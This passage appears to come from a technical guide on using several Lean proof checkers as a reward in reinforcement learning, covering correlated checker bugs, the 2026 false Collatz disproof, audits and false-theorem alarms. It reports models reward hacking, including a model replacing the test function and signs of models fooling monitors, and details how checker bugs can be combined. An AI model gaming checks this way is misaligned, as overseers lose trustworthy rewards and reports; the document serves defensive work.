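p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each err with probability p = 0.001 and their errors have correlation ρ = 0.1, the probability that both err is 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about a hundred times higher than if their errors were uncorrelated.

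Checkers written by teams that never communicate can still make correlated errors. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) traced this to inputs that differ in difficulty. Suppose 1% of submissions are hard, and each checker independently gets 10% of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. Each checker then errs on 1% × 10% of all submissions, or 1 in 1,000. Both err on 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between their errors.

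In training, these rates describe only the submissions that the policy writes at the start. At 256 rollouts per update, a joint error with a rate of 1 in a million first appears after about 3,900 updates on average, compared with about 40 for a rate of 1 in 10,000, but training can then make it common. The initial rate therefore matters less than whether the policy can find an input that all the checkers wrongly accept. If it can, a low initial rate only delays the problem. Even two rather buggy checkers can together reject every wrong submission the policy finds, provided that their errors don't overlap on any of those submissions.

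A developer should reward a submission only when every checker accepts it, with no partial reward for passing some of them. A submission that fools only one checker then gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. If passing one of two checkers earned half the reward, the policy would learn to fool the weaker one, and it could then search for a variation that also fools the other.

### Separately written programs that failed together

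In the 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote on the outputs, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program.

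Twenty-three versions were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions had failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Some of these shared failures occurred because students had made equivalent logical mistakes, and others because different mistakes happened to cause failures on the same inputs.

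Their published counts also give the failure rates for randomly chosen groups of versions:

| Group | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | About 700 | |
| Two versions, both wrong | About 13 | About 0.4 |
| Three versions, at least two wrong | About 37 | About 1 |

Adding versions therefore helped a great deal, but far less than the independence calculation promised.

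Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the development process had been too loose, and that a stricter one would have prevented or removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, and had never claimed that several versions were no better than one. Their reply is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about proof checkers. The result is good evidence against multiplying error rates, but how often the programs fail together depends on the programs and the people who wrote them. The experiment also used random inputs, whereas a policy in training comes to favour inputs that the checkers get wrong.

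### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps and depended on no axioms. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Chris Bailey's nanoda, the main external checker.

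The two checkers had unrelated bugs, as de Moura explains in his postmortem:

| Checker | What it left unchecked |
|---|---|
| Official kernel | Arguments to a nested type's parameter when no field of the type used that parameter |
| nanoda, before its fix | Whether a projection named the same structure as the value it was applied to |
| lean4lean | The same arguments as the official kernel |

The disproof put a malformed projection in the place that the official kernel skipped. nanoda inspected that place, but its own bug made it accept the projection. lean4lean had inherited the official kernel's bug along with the kernel's code for inductive types.

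The pair was therefore vulnerable even though the two checkers had different bugs. Having different bugs might have been enough protection if the official kernel's mistake had been narrower, but the kernel ignored the argument completely, so an attacker could supply any argument the other checker would accept. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the official kernel's bug lends itself to being combined with another checker's bug in this way.

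Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a message to a security mailing list, says that no stable release contained the fix as of 2 August, but the developers are the better authority on their own releases. Brossard also credits Gopinathan with the discovery, while Lean's release notes credit Kumar with the discovery and Gopinathan with the report. Brossard built a proof that 0 = 1 from the same bug, and Lean's replay tool, leanchecker, accepted that proof too.

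Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and Bailey had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. Either possibility is a risk for a developer who runs an old checker, because a policy might recall a published bug from its earlier training or find the bug itself.

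De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both checkers. He is right about this episode, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. But a model could still find and combine two bugs, and de Moura himself seems to expect more exploits. Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The organisation behind Lean has promised to invest in more testing and independent checkers.

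In the essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether human readers will still be able to tell when a proof cheats, as a comment on the essay says they could with the Collatz proof. Max expects that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, bets against it because exploits tend to be brittle and Lean provides many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. His argument is plausible for a famous theorem, but nobody will spend an afternoon examining each rollout in a training run. Max also says it is unclear whether all the bugs OpenAI reported to Lean's developers came from deliberate searches or whether some turned up as reward hacking.

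### When unrelated checkers shared a bug

The August 2026 fixes include cases where a second checker worked perfectly and one where it did not. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* compares the official kernel with nanoda on three bugs and also mentions lean4lean for one of them.

| What the official kernel or its runtime left unchecked | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Whether cached equalities gave consistent answers | Rejected both known exploits | Rejects a test based on this bug |
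| Whether a term had a proper type before the kernel treated it as ordinary data | Accepted the same false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Whether a count of references to an object had overflowed | Not affected | Possibly affected, since it uses Lean's runtime |

The results in the second row are the opposite of what the checkers' histories would suggest. nanoda, a separate implementation in another language, accepted the same false proof as the official kernel. The developers' version of lean4lean apparently lacked the bug, even though lean4lean derives from that kernel. Shared code makes shared bugs more likely, but a developer can't tell from ancestry alone which exploits a given pair of checkers will catch.

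One reason unrelated checkers make similar mistakes is that they have little to work from except the official kernel. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the specification for external checkers was unclear. For instance, an early version of nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. This couldn't be used to prove False, and James Hanson asked whether it mattered. Breitner thought checkers should agree with the official kernel on such points because they had little else to rely on, and Bailey added the missing check. But checkers that copy the official kernel's behaviour may also copy its mistakes.

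### Shared errors in the Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 as a place to compare checkers on exported proofs. It had five checkers by late February and listed 36 entries on 28 November, in languages that included COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The Arena ran them on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer.

Fifteen entries rejected every invalid proof, among them the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Nine entries accepted at least one. Between them, those nine accepted 14 of the invalid proofs, and seven of the 14 got past two or more entries:

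| Invalid proof | Entries that accepted it |
|---|---|
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested` | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean, vow-lean-kernel, metalean-slow, metalean-fast |
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel` | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean |
| `nested-name-capture` | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, nanoclo-fortran |
| `nested-rec-rule-nfields` | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, nanoclo-fortran |
| `nested-rec-hijack` | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, rpylean |
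| `const-level-arity` | canonical-min, rpylean |
| `inductive-undeclared-universe` | vow-lean-kernel, nanoclo-fortran |

Some of this overlap probably comes from shared ancestry. The two metalean entries have the same version code, and nanoclo-fortran, judging by its name, appears to be a translation of nanoclo. It accepts both invalid proofs that nanoclo accepts and four others, so the translation may have kept nanoclo's errors and added new ones. But every row also includes entries with no obvious connection. The six entries in the first row use five programming languages and appear to belong to four projects.

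Excluding pairs within the metalean and nanoclo families, there are 23 cases in which two entries accept the same invalid proof. A rough calculation predicts only three or four if each entry's errors fell at random among the 97 tests. This comparison exaggerates the dependence somewhat, since many tests are easy and people wrote others because some checker had failed them. Still, the pattern resembles Knight and Leveson's. Judging by the test names, five of the seven shared errors concern recursors or nested types, the part of Lean's logic that has also caused the official kernel so much trouble.

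### What a clean score leaves open

In February 2026, Breitner reported that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean could each pass all of the Arena's tests, though not all at the same time. The bug behind the Collatz disproof was already in the official kernel, but no test covered it because nobody knew about it. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

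The Arena now has a test for it. *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that an old official kernel accepts the invalid proof, while nanoda and lean4lean reject it. By the end of November, metalean-fast was the only entry that still accepted it. *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another late addition, a proof of False that several official versions, including 4.33.0, had accepted. These tests stop known bugs from returning unnoticed.

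But even a test for a known bug may catch only one way of exploiting it. The official kernel's faulty check for propositions, which nanoda shared, led to a test case that other kernels reject, according to the page for *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*. The false proof that nanoda accepted must have been a different one. A developer who compared the two checkers with only this test case would have concluded that nanoda did not have the bug.

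The 97 correct rejections can't be used to estimate an error rate for training. That would require the tests to be a random sample of the invalid proofs the policy will write, but the policy's later submissions depend on which earlier ones the checkers accept.

### Choosing checkers that differ

The official kernel and nanoda are the natural starting pair for Lean. They have different authors, are written in different languages and share little code, and Comparator already supports both. The search in March 2026 also showed that nanoda is not free of bugs, but many people have examined it.

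lean4lean adds less protection than a fully independent checker would. The Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page says it is "not really an independent implementation", and it shares Lean's runtime and arithmetic library with the official kernel. But it has caught a bug that nanoda missed, and Carneiro's partial correctness proof covers some of its code. It can be useful as a third checker, but it shouldn't replace nanoda as the second.

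Several other entries are variations on existing checkers. The Arena describes sonanoda, an entry from an earlier round, as an experimental fork of nanoda that skips some comparisons between the types of proofs. By contrast, the *Checker "kiota"* page describes a Rust kernel written from scratch that derives some rules for inductive types itself instead of trusting the export. Judging by names alone, the 36 entries come from at most about 28 projects. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm have the same version code, and tenet exists in C#, Haskell and Java.

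A different language removes some shared faults even when the algorithm is the same. The reference-count bug affected only checkers that run on Lean's runtime, and Lean's release notes say that kernels which don't use GMP will catch errors caused by that arithmetic library. But a new language does nothing about a missing check that the programmer faithfully translates. To compare candidates, a developer can look at:

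- **Code.** Whether one started as a fork or a port of the other, especially in its treatment of inductive types.
- **Language and libraries.** Whether they share a runtime, an arithmetic library or the program that reads exports.
- **Authors.** Whether the same person wrote both. Two checkers written by the same language model may also share its misunderstandings.
- **Method.** Whether one reaches its verdict differently. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler forms, and it caught both exploits of the caching bug.

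### Unanimity, majority and declined checks

For a reward, unanimity is the better voting rule. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly accepts 0.1% of submissions and wrongly rejects 2% of valid ones, with independent errors:

| Rule | All three wrongly accept, or enough do to pass | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 1 in a billion | 5.9% |
| Two of three must accept | About 3 in a million | 0.12% |

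The absolute rates are no more reliable than the earlier ones, but majority voting does involve a trade-off. It keeps many valid proofs from being rejected, but it also lets a policy succeed by fooling any two of the three checkers. With only the official kernel and nanoda, the policy would have to fool both of them. Adding lean4lean and switching to a majority vote could therefore make the reward easier to exploit than with two checkers.

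The recent bugs show how a majority vote could accept a false proof. Kumar's bug was in both the official kernel and lean4lean, so those two could have outvoted an up-to-date nanoda. With the faulty test for propositions, the official kernel and nanoda could have outvoted lean4lean. Requiring all three checkers to accept a proof would have blocked the false one in both cases, provided that the Lean developers are right about lean4lean.

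Requiring unanimity also makes it safe to add a checker with a short track record. As long as the checker runs in its own process, it can only turn acceptances into rejections. If it is unsound, adding it only wastes some computing time, but replacing nanoda with it could let through invalid proofs that nanoda would have rejected.

A checker can also decline, meaning that it gives no verdict because it doesn't support some feature, runs out of time or crashes. The Arena leaves declined tests out of its correctness scores, which is reasonable when many entries are unfinished. For example, an entry called mini accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs but declines 21 of them. Ignoring declines would be dangerous in training, because a policy could learn to include a feature that the stricter checker doesn't support, and the reward would then depend only on the other checker.

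The safe rule is to require an explicit acceptance from every checker. If one checker declines too many valid proofs, the developer can restrict the tasks to features it supports or choose another checker in advance. The reward script should not keep trying checkers until enough of them accept, because that would bring back something like a majority vote.

Declines and rejections should still be logged separately, because they call for different responses. If one checker rejects a proof that another accepts, that may be the first sign of an exploit, while many timeouts usually mean the limit should be raised. Some tools don't distinguish the two. The Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page notes that its nanoda integration reports every failure as a rejection, so a developer who copies that integration would have to read the error output to learn why a check failed.

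Not every disagreement points to a soundness bug either. The official kernel and nanoda disagree on five of the Arena's 30 corner cases. Only nanoda accepts three of them, and only the official kernel accepts the other two. The Arena describes these cases as not known to matter for soundness and rare in practice. A developer can keep them as a reference set for recognising harmless differences during training.

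### Keeping every checker patched

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean published four releases with soundness fixes, at intervals of 6, 13 and 11 days. A month-long training run could have started with a checker that had no publicly known holes and finished with one that had several. Not every fix was urgent, since some of the bugs did not affect Comparator users, according to Lean's notes for version 4.33.0.

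A higher version number isn't always safer. VulnCheck lists 4.32.2 as fixed but the preview release 4.33.0-rc1 as affected. Waiting for security database entries would be too slow, since VulnCheck published this one on 20 August, 23 days after the fix. Brossard complained that the Lean project offered no private way to report vulnerabilities. Gopinathan's short proof of False was therefore public from the moment he reported the bug, and anyone running the old version was exposed.

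Upgrading one checker can break another. lean4lean compares Lean's basic definitions with the versions it expects, so it is sensitive to the version of Lean. In February, Breitner found that updating the Arena's test files to make nanoda accept one proof caused problems for lean4lean. Developers under pressure to keep a run going might then drop the failing checker and lose its protection when they need it.

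A workable routine follows the release notes of every checker, not just Lean's, and treats a soundness fix as a reason to pause rewards:

1. Stop paying rewards if the bug could affect exported proofs.
2. Install the fixed version, and run it on the Arena's tests and the pipeline's own set of valid proofs.
3. Replay the stored exports of accepted submissions from earlier in the run. Brossard likewise advises organisations to re-check existing proofs with a patched kernel.
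4. If any stored proof now fails, find out when the policy began to produce proofs like it, and return to a model from before that point.
5. Resume only when every checker gives verdicts on the same version of the library.

### What the extra checks cost

The Arena measures how much computation each checker needs to check all of Mathlib. It counts processor instructions and converts them to time at a fixed rate, so the figures are comparable across machines but don't reflect the speedup from using several processor cores. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, takes 33.7 minutes by this measure.

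| Additional checker | Language | Time for Mathlib | Extra computation | Result on the 247 tests with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | 3% | All correct |
| gruszka | Rust | 77 seconds | 4% | All correct |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 47% | Declined two valid proofs |
| ind-models | Lean | 36.0 minutes | 107% | All correct |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 120% | Rejected seven valid proofs |

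nanoda therefore adds about half as much computation again, and using lean4lean as well would bring the total to 2.7 times that of the official kernel alone. Bailey attributes nanoda's speed to its having only one job, which allows simpler data structures and memory management. The newest checkers are far faster still, but speed usually requires the kind of shortcuts and caching that have caused bugs before, and they have had less time for anyone to find them. Under unanimity, a developer can add one to the official kernel and nanoda for very little and let it veto proofs.

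The percentages are only a rough guide to the computation needed per rollout. Replaying only a submission's own additions takes far less time than checking all of Mathlib, and the checkers' relative speeds vary with the proof. nanoda needs less than half as much computation as the official kernel for Mathlib, but about 31 times as much for one small test, `let-fold`. lean4lean needs 79 times as much as the official kernel for another. Both tests still finish within seconds, but a time limit based on average proofs could make a checker decline unusual valid ones. Setting a separate limit for each checker, based on the slowest valid proofs in a test set, avoids many of these false rejections.

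## Running the hardened checker inside a training loop

A clean build, an export, the audits and several checkers can take minutes for one proof, and a training run may produce millions of proofs, most of them wrong. Developers can avoid most of this work by running a quick check on every proof first and the full check only on those that pass.

### A cheap filter before the full check

The filter compiles each submission in a pool of warm Lean workers. It rejects the submission if Lean reports an error or a gap, or if the required theorem is missing. As an illustration, suppose that a run produces a million rollouts, that 5% of them pass the filter, and that a full check takes 20 seconds on one processor:

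- Full check on every rollout: 1,000,000 × 20 s = 20,000,000 s, or about 5,600 CPU-hours
- Full check after the filter: 50,000 × 20 s = 1,000,000 s, or about 280 CPU-hours

The second figure doesn't include the filter. At ten seconds per rollout, the rough estimate given earlier for Kimina Lean Server, the filter adds about 2,800 CPU-hours, ten times as much as the remaining full checks. So before starting Lean, it is worth rejecting submissions that are empty or never mention the required theorem.

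Measured times are longer. *AXLE* compares the fast check in Axiom Math's tool with SafeVerify and Comparator on 1,000 requests from real use, with four running at a time and a limit of 600 seconds each. Each average below is the total time divided by the number of requests.

| Check | Median time | Average time | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom Math's fast check | 0.97 s | 9.2 s | 100% |
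| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37 s | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 151 s | 93.8% |

At these averages, running Comparator on a million rollouts would take about 42,000 hours of worker time. Running the fast check on all of them and Comparator on 5% would take about 4,700 hours, with the fast check taking more than half of that time. Comparator and SafeVerify are slow partly because they reload the library and replay declarations for every request, so a pipeline that checks its library only once could be faster.

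The filter would also prevent most of Comparator's timeouts. Comparator ran out of time on 62 proofs, and the published counts imply that the fast check had accepted at most one of them, so at least 61 would never have reached Comparator.

On the remaining 938 requests, the fast check and Comparator always agreed. This is limited evidence that the fast check's acceptances are reliable, because the two accepted only 58 of those proofs. Even if 5% of the fast check's acceptances were wrong, a sample of 58 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The requests also didn't come from a policy trained against the fast check. *AXLE* acknowledges that a trick like Limperg's would get past the fast check, but still recommends the check for reinforcement learning. It is a good filter for training, though a poor choice as the only source of reward.

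Since the full check never sees what the filter rejects, the filter should accept when in doubt.

### Predicted verdicts and waiting time

Another way to save time is to train a model to predict Lean's verdict. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* tests this on a prover with 8 billion parameters. For each batch, Lean and the predictor ran side by side for about 90 seconds. The training program kept the verdicts that Lean had reached by then, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by 31%, and the prover's final score on miniF2F was 62.2%, compared with 62.4% using Lean alone.

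The predictor became less reliable as the policy trained against it. Its false-positive rate rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250, and in a run with a much weaker predictor the rate reached 99.6%. Lean still decided some of the verdicts, which may have limited the damage, and a longer run might have had a different result. The predictor would be much safer as a filter in front of Lean, because Lean would check every proof it passed and its only possible errors would be false rejections. On the paper's benchmark, it kept 97.4% of the valid proofs.

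Whether checking slows training depends on the rest of the pipeline. In those experiments, scoring with Lean alone took about 420 of the 1,050 seconds in each step. In a separate test, going from 64 to 96 workers raised throughput by less than 1%, because each batch had to wait for its slowest proofs. *JURY-RL* (2026) reports that Lean checks on 128 answers added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100. But *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) found that checking was not the bottleneck for a model with 35 billion parameters. The checks ran while the model was generating other answers, so shortening their time limit didn't shorten the step.

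Both systems also cache verdicts, so they don't check identical submissions twice. In *JURY-RL*, caching gradually removed most of the added time. Each cached verdict needs a record of the checker, library and challenge versions that produced it. Otherwise, the cache could keep rewarding an exploit after the developer patches the checker.

### What to reward when there is no verdict

Under a fail-closed rule, a failed check earns nothing, but the next step depends on why it failed:

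| What happened | Reward | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every required checker accepted | 1 | Archive the proof |
| A checker rejected the proof | 0 | Investigate if another checker accepted it |
| The check ran out of time or memory | 0 | Re-check a sample with a higher limit |
| A checker declined an unsupported feature | 0 | Restrict the tasks or change the checker before the next run |
| A checker crashed | 0 | Replace the worker and study the submission |
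| The machine failed before the check began | None yet | Run the check on another machine |

A rollout that gets a reward of zero can still affect the update, unlike one that is left out. When one rollout in a group of eight passes, each failed rollout gets an adjusted reward of about −0.4. If the training program left out rollouts that crashed the checker, a bad submission could avoid this penalty by causing a crash. The program should therefore leave out a rollout only when the submission can't have caused the failure.

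Training loops commonly count timeouts as failures. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a 15-second limit, after which both the proof and its individual tactics received no reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* sets limits of 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, a verifier for Python programs.

The disadvantage of a time limit is that it biases the reward against proofs that take a long time to check, which are often long or involve heavy computation. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, 870 of 24,359 candidate proofs exceeded a 60-second limit. When given ten minutes each, 797 of these finished, and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid. So about 2% of all the candidates were valid proofs that would have earned no reward under the 60-second limit.

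When the researchers cut the time limit during training from 60 to 13 seconds, the trained prover's success rate fell from 62.4% to 59.8% on a first attempt and from 71.3% to 69.7% within 32 attempts. These figures appear to come from one training run per limit, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

To reduce the bias, the developer can re-check timed-out proofs while training continues and use the valid ones as examples in later fine-tuning. The developer can also limit heartbeats, Lean's own count of computation steps, so that valid proofs don't fail because the machine is busy. A submission can raise that limit, so the pipeline still needs a time limit outside Lean.

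### Auditing a random fraction

If the full check is too slow to run on every accepted rollout, the developer can run it on a random fraction *f* and penalise any exploit it catches. Suppose an exploit that escapes earns 1, a caught one costs *c*, and honest work succeeds with probability *p*. The exploit's average reward is (1 − *f*) − *f* × *c*. This is less than the average reward for honest work, *p*, only if:

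c > (1 − f − p) / f

If audits cover 10% of rollouts and honest work succeeds 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed (1 − 0.1 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 8.5.

| Accepted rollouts audited | Penalty must exceed, if honest work succeeds 5% of the time | Penalty must exceed, if it succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 49 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0 |

If honest work succeeds 5% of the time and there is no penalty for a caught exploit, audits would have to cover more than 95% of accepted rollouts to deter exploits. Random audits are therefore least useful on hard theorems, where exploits raise the expected reward most.

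The formula assumes that the audit always detects the exploit. If it detects the exploit only half the time, auditing 10% of rollouts has the same effect as auditing 5%, and the required penalty rises to 18. No penalty deters an exploit that the full check also accepts. The policy must also be unable to predict which rollouts will be audited, so a process outside the sandbox should choose them after submission.

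A less obvious assumption is that a larger penalty has a larger effect on training. This isn't true of the training loop described at the beginning, which divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. Take a group with one exploit and seven failed honest attempts. If the exploit escapes, its adjusted reward is about +2.6. If the audit catches it, the adjusted reward is about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, because the division cancels the penalty's size. With 10% audits, the average is:

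0.9 × 2.6 − 0.1 × 2.6 ≈ +2.1

Training would therefore still reinforce the exploit. The developer can apply the penalty after the division or use a training method that doesn't divide, such as Dr. GRPO. Gupta and Joshi describe corrections for noisy rewards that must also come after the division, which would otherwise cancel them.

Large penalties can also discourage valid proofs. Suppose the full check always times out on a certain kind of valid proof, and the developer treats the timeout as a caught exploit. With 10% audits and a penalty of 8.5, such a proof earns 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 on average instead of 1. Only confirmed exploits should therefore be penalized.

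In the thread that GasStationManager started, Rute suggested a different schedule, with a fast checker in the training loop, periodic tests with a stricter one, and strict checks on all published results. This is a good way to find holes if the developer stops training when a strict test fails. Occasionally mixing in correct rewards is less effective. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which using a faultless checker on every tenth step meant that performance that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a faultless checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept using the exploit.

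For most Lean training, it is simpler to run both the official kernel and nanoda on every accepted rollout and reserve random audits for slower checks, such as running a third checker. The audits also help estimate how common exploits are. If 5,000 random audits find no exploit, exploits that the audits can detect probably make up less than 0.06% of accepted rollouts, though that share may rise as the policy changes.

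### Testing the checker before training

Developers can find some holes in a checker before a model learns to exploit them. The fuzzing method in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* starts with tasks whose answers are known and alters those answers in specific ways to make them wrong. It then gives each wrong answer to the checker under test and to a stricter version. An answer that only the checker under test accepts points to a missing test.

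The paper's code checker, which contained deliberate faults, accepted 55% of the wrong programs. It accepted 26% after it stopped counting printed text as evidence of a correct result, and none after hidden tests were added. A simple search with access only to the rewards found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials on mathematics, and did equally well on structured tool calls. These searches chose from a fixed set of templates, and the faults were deliberate, so their speed is weak evidence of how soon a policy would find a hole in a good Lean pipeline.

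In one test, an existing validator rejected all 80 of the bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Lean can likewise reject a test proof because of outdated syntax rather than the intended defect. Each invalid test proof should therefore have a valid twin that differs only in the defect, and the pipeline should accept the twin.

A test set for Lean could include:

- valid proofs with a gap or an extra axiom in one of their lemmas
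- valid proofs of a different theorem with the right name
- the source-level tricks that Meituan's team found, and Rute's redefinition of addition
- the invalid exports in the Lean Kernel Arena
- submissions that crash the worker, never finish or print a false success message

These submissions should go through the whole pipeline, including the reward script, because a correct rejection by the kernel is useless if the script ignores it.

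### False theorems as alarms

A test set can't cover exploits that nobody has thought of. GasStationManager therefore proposed adding known false theorems to the training set. If the pipeline accepts a proof of one, it has a flaw. Another version includes both a theorem and its negation, and raises an alarm if the pipeline accepts proofs of both. This works even when nobody knows which is true.

Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove an obviously false statement, though it might try to prove a less obviously false one. The accidentally false theorems in existing benchmarks are good candidates because they look like ordinary problems. Before using one, the developer should have the kernel check a proof of its negation.

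The earlier calculation of a spreading exploit gives a rough estimate of when an alarm would sound. It began with an exploit in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. If each update uses 256 rollouts and 1% of them are on false theorems, the chance of an alarm by the eighth update is about 50%, and by then 17% of rollouts use the exploit. If 10% are on false theorems, the chance is about 70% by the sixth update, when only 3% of rollouts use the exploit. The calculation assumes that the exploit works on every theorem and that the policy uses it as often on false theorems as on true ones.

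False theorems waste computing time but otherwise do little harm to training, because honest attempts at them all fail, and a group in which every rollout fails doesn't change the model.

GasStationManager worried that throwing away models that trigger an alarm would leave models that had "evolved" to avoid the traps. This could happen if the developer left the hole open and continued training from another version of the model. Once the hole is closed, the exploit earns no reward on any theorem, so the model gains much less by avoiding the traps. The developer also shouldn't penalise the model when the checker accepts its proof of a false theorem, because this would teach it to use the exploit only on true ones.

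This kind of alarm can detect a fault anywhere between the source file and the reward, but not a valid proof of a badly written theorem, like those Tan's model exploited in Dafny.

### After the discovery of a hole

When an alarm or an audit reveals an exploit, the developer can follow the same routine as for a published soundness fix, from pausing rewards to returning to an earlier model. If there is no patch yet, the developer first has to reproduce the exploit outside training and repair the layer that failed. The developer then adds the submission that revealed the exploit, and a closely matching valid one, to the test set.

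Re-scoring past proofs requires an archive, which should contain the source, the exported declarations, the challenge, each checker's verdict and version, and the update at which the model produced the proof for every accepted rollout. The source of rejected rollouts is also worth keeping, because failed attempts to tamper with the checker can be an early warning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which early attempts failed, became rarer and later succeeded.

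The new check should cover the whole archive, not just proofs that resemble the known exploit. Vamshi and Yang, for example, audited every compiled proof, including those without `apply?`. When a rejected proof contained the suspicious code, they also removed that code and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled, which helps distinguish an exploit from a harmless use of the same tactic.

The re-scored archive shows when the policy was first rewarded for the exploit, often well before the reward curve looks unusual. In the earlier calculation, the first rewarded exploit is likely by the third or fourth update, but the acceptance rate doesn't double until the seventh. Restarting from the point where the curve jumps is therefore risky. Meituan's team did roughly this, and the repaired run still produced many proofs that failed the new check.

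The cautious choice is to discard every checkpoint (a saved version of the model) made after the first rewarded exploit. This may be wasteful if the exploit appeared once and did not recur for a thousand updates. A developer who wants to keep a later checkpoint can sample 10,000 rollouts from it, without training on them, and run both the old and the patched checker on each. If the old checker accepts none that the patched one rejects, the exploit's rate is probably below 0.03%. Running the same test on the original model shows whether training made the exploit more common.

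Proofs from the affected period may also have entered fine-tuning data. Khalifa and colleagues found that even a small amount of hacking in such data can carry over into later training. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the fine-tuning examples by their true reward removed the inherited hacking. The developer should likewise remove the invalid proofs from any fine-tuning data and delete the old checker's cached verdicts.

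### Withholding the reward or discarding the rollout

When the full check catches an exploit, the developer can penalise the rollout or screen it, which means removing it from the update. A 2025 benchmark compared the two methods by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on LeetCode programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that ran the tests. At first, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. In every run without an intervention, it discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it hacked 79% of the time.

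The penalty in this benchmark equalled the reward for a correct answer, so a caught exploit earned the same reward as a failed attempt. A reward script that gives zero for rejected proofs has the same effect. With a monitor that always recognised the hack, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. In both cases, the models also wrote better code than a model trained without the loophole. Under screening, the model kept trying to replace the test function, apparently because removing successful hacks did not discourage related behaviour.

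The difference between screening and penalties was larger with less accurate monitors. Across these monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. One monitor, a language-model judge, caught 85–95% of the hacks but was right only about half the time because it also flagged many honest answers. Penalties from this judge still prevented hacking, but screening failed to prevent it in two of three runs. When monitors were equally accurate, however, screening led to slightly better code than penalties did, probably because mistaken penalties discourage good work.

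The one failure with penalties fits the audit formula. The monitor in that run was 90% accurate. A correct answer was worth 3 points, plus 0.5 for the right format, so a hack earned 3.5 points if it escaped and 0.5 if the monitor caught it:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Most honest attempts failed and earned only 0.5, so hacking still yielded a higher reward than a failed attempt. In the formula, this corresponds to an audit rate of 90% with no extra penalty, which is enough only if honest work succeeds more than 10% of the time.

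The researchers also saw signs that models had learned to exploit the monitors. In runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. The judge was worse at assessing long answers, and in one run the answers became much longer. In a run with a probe, which monitors the model's internal activity, the answers gained unnecessary comments and inaccurate explanations. There were too few runs to show that the models had learned these changes to avoid detection.

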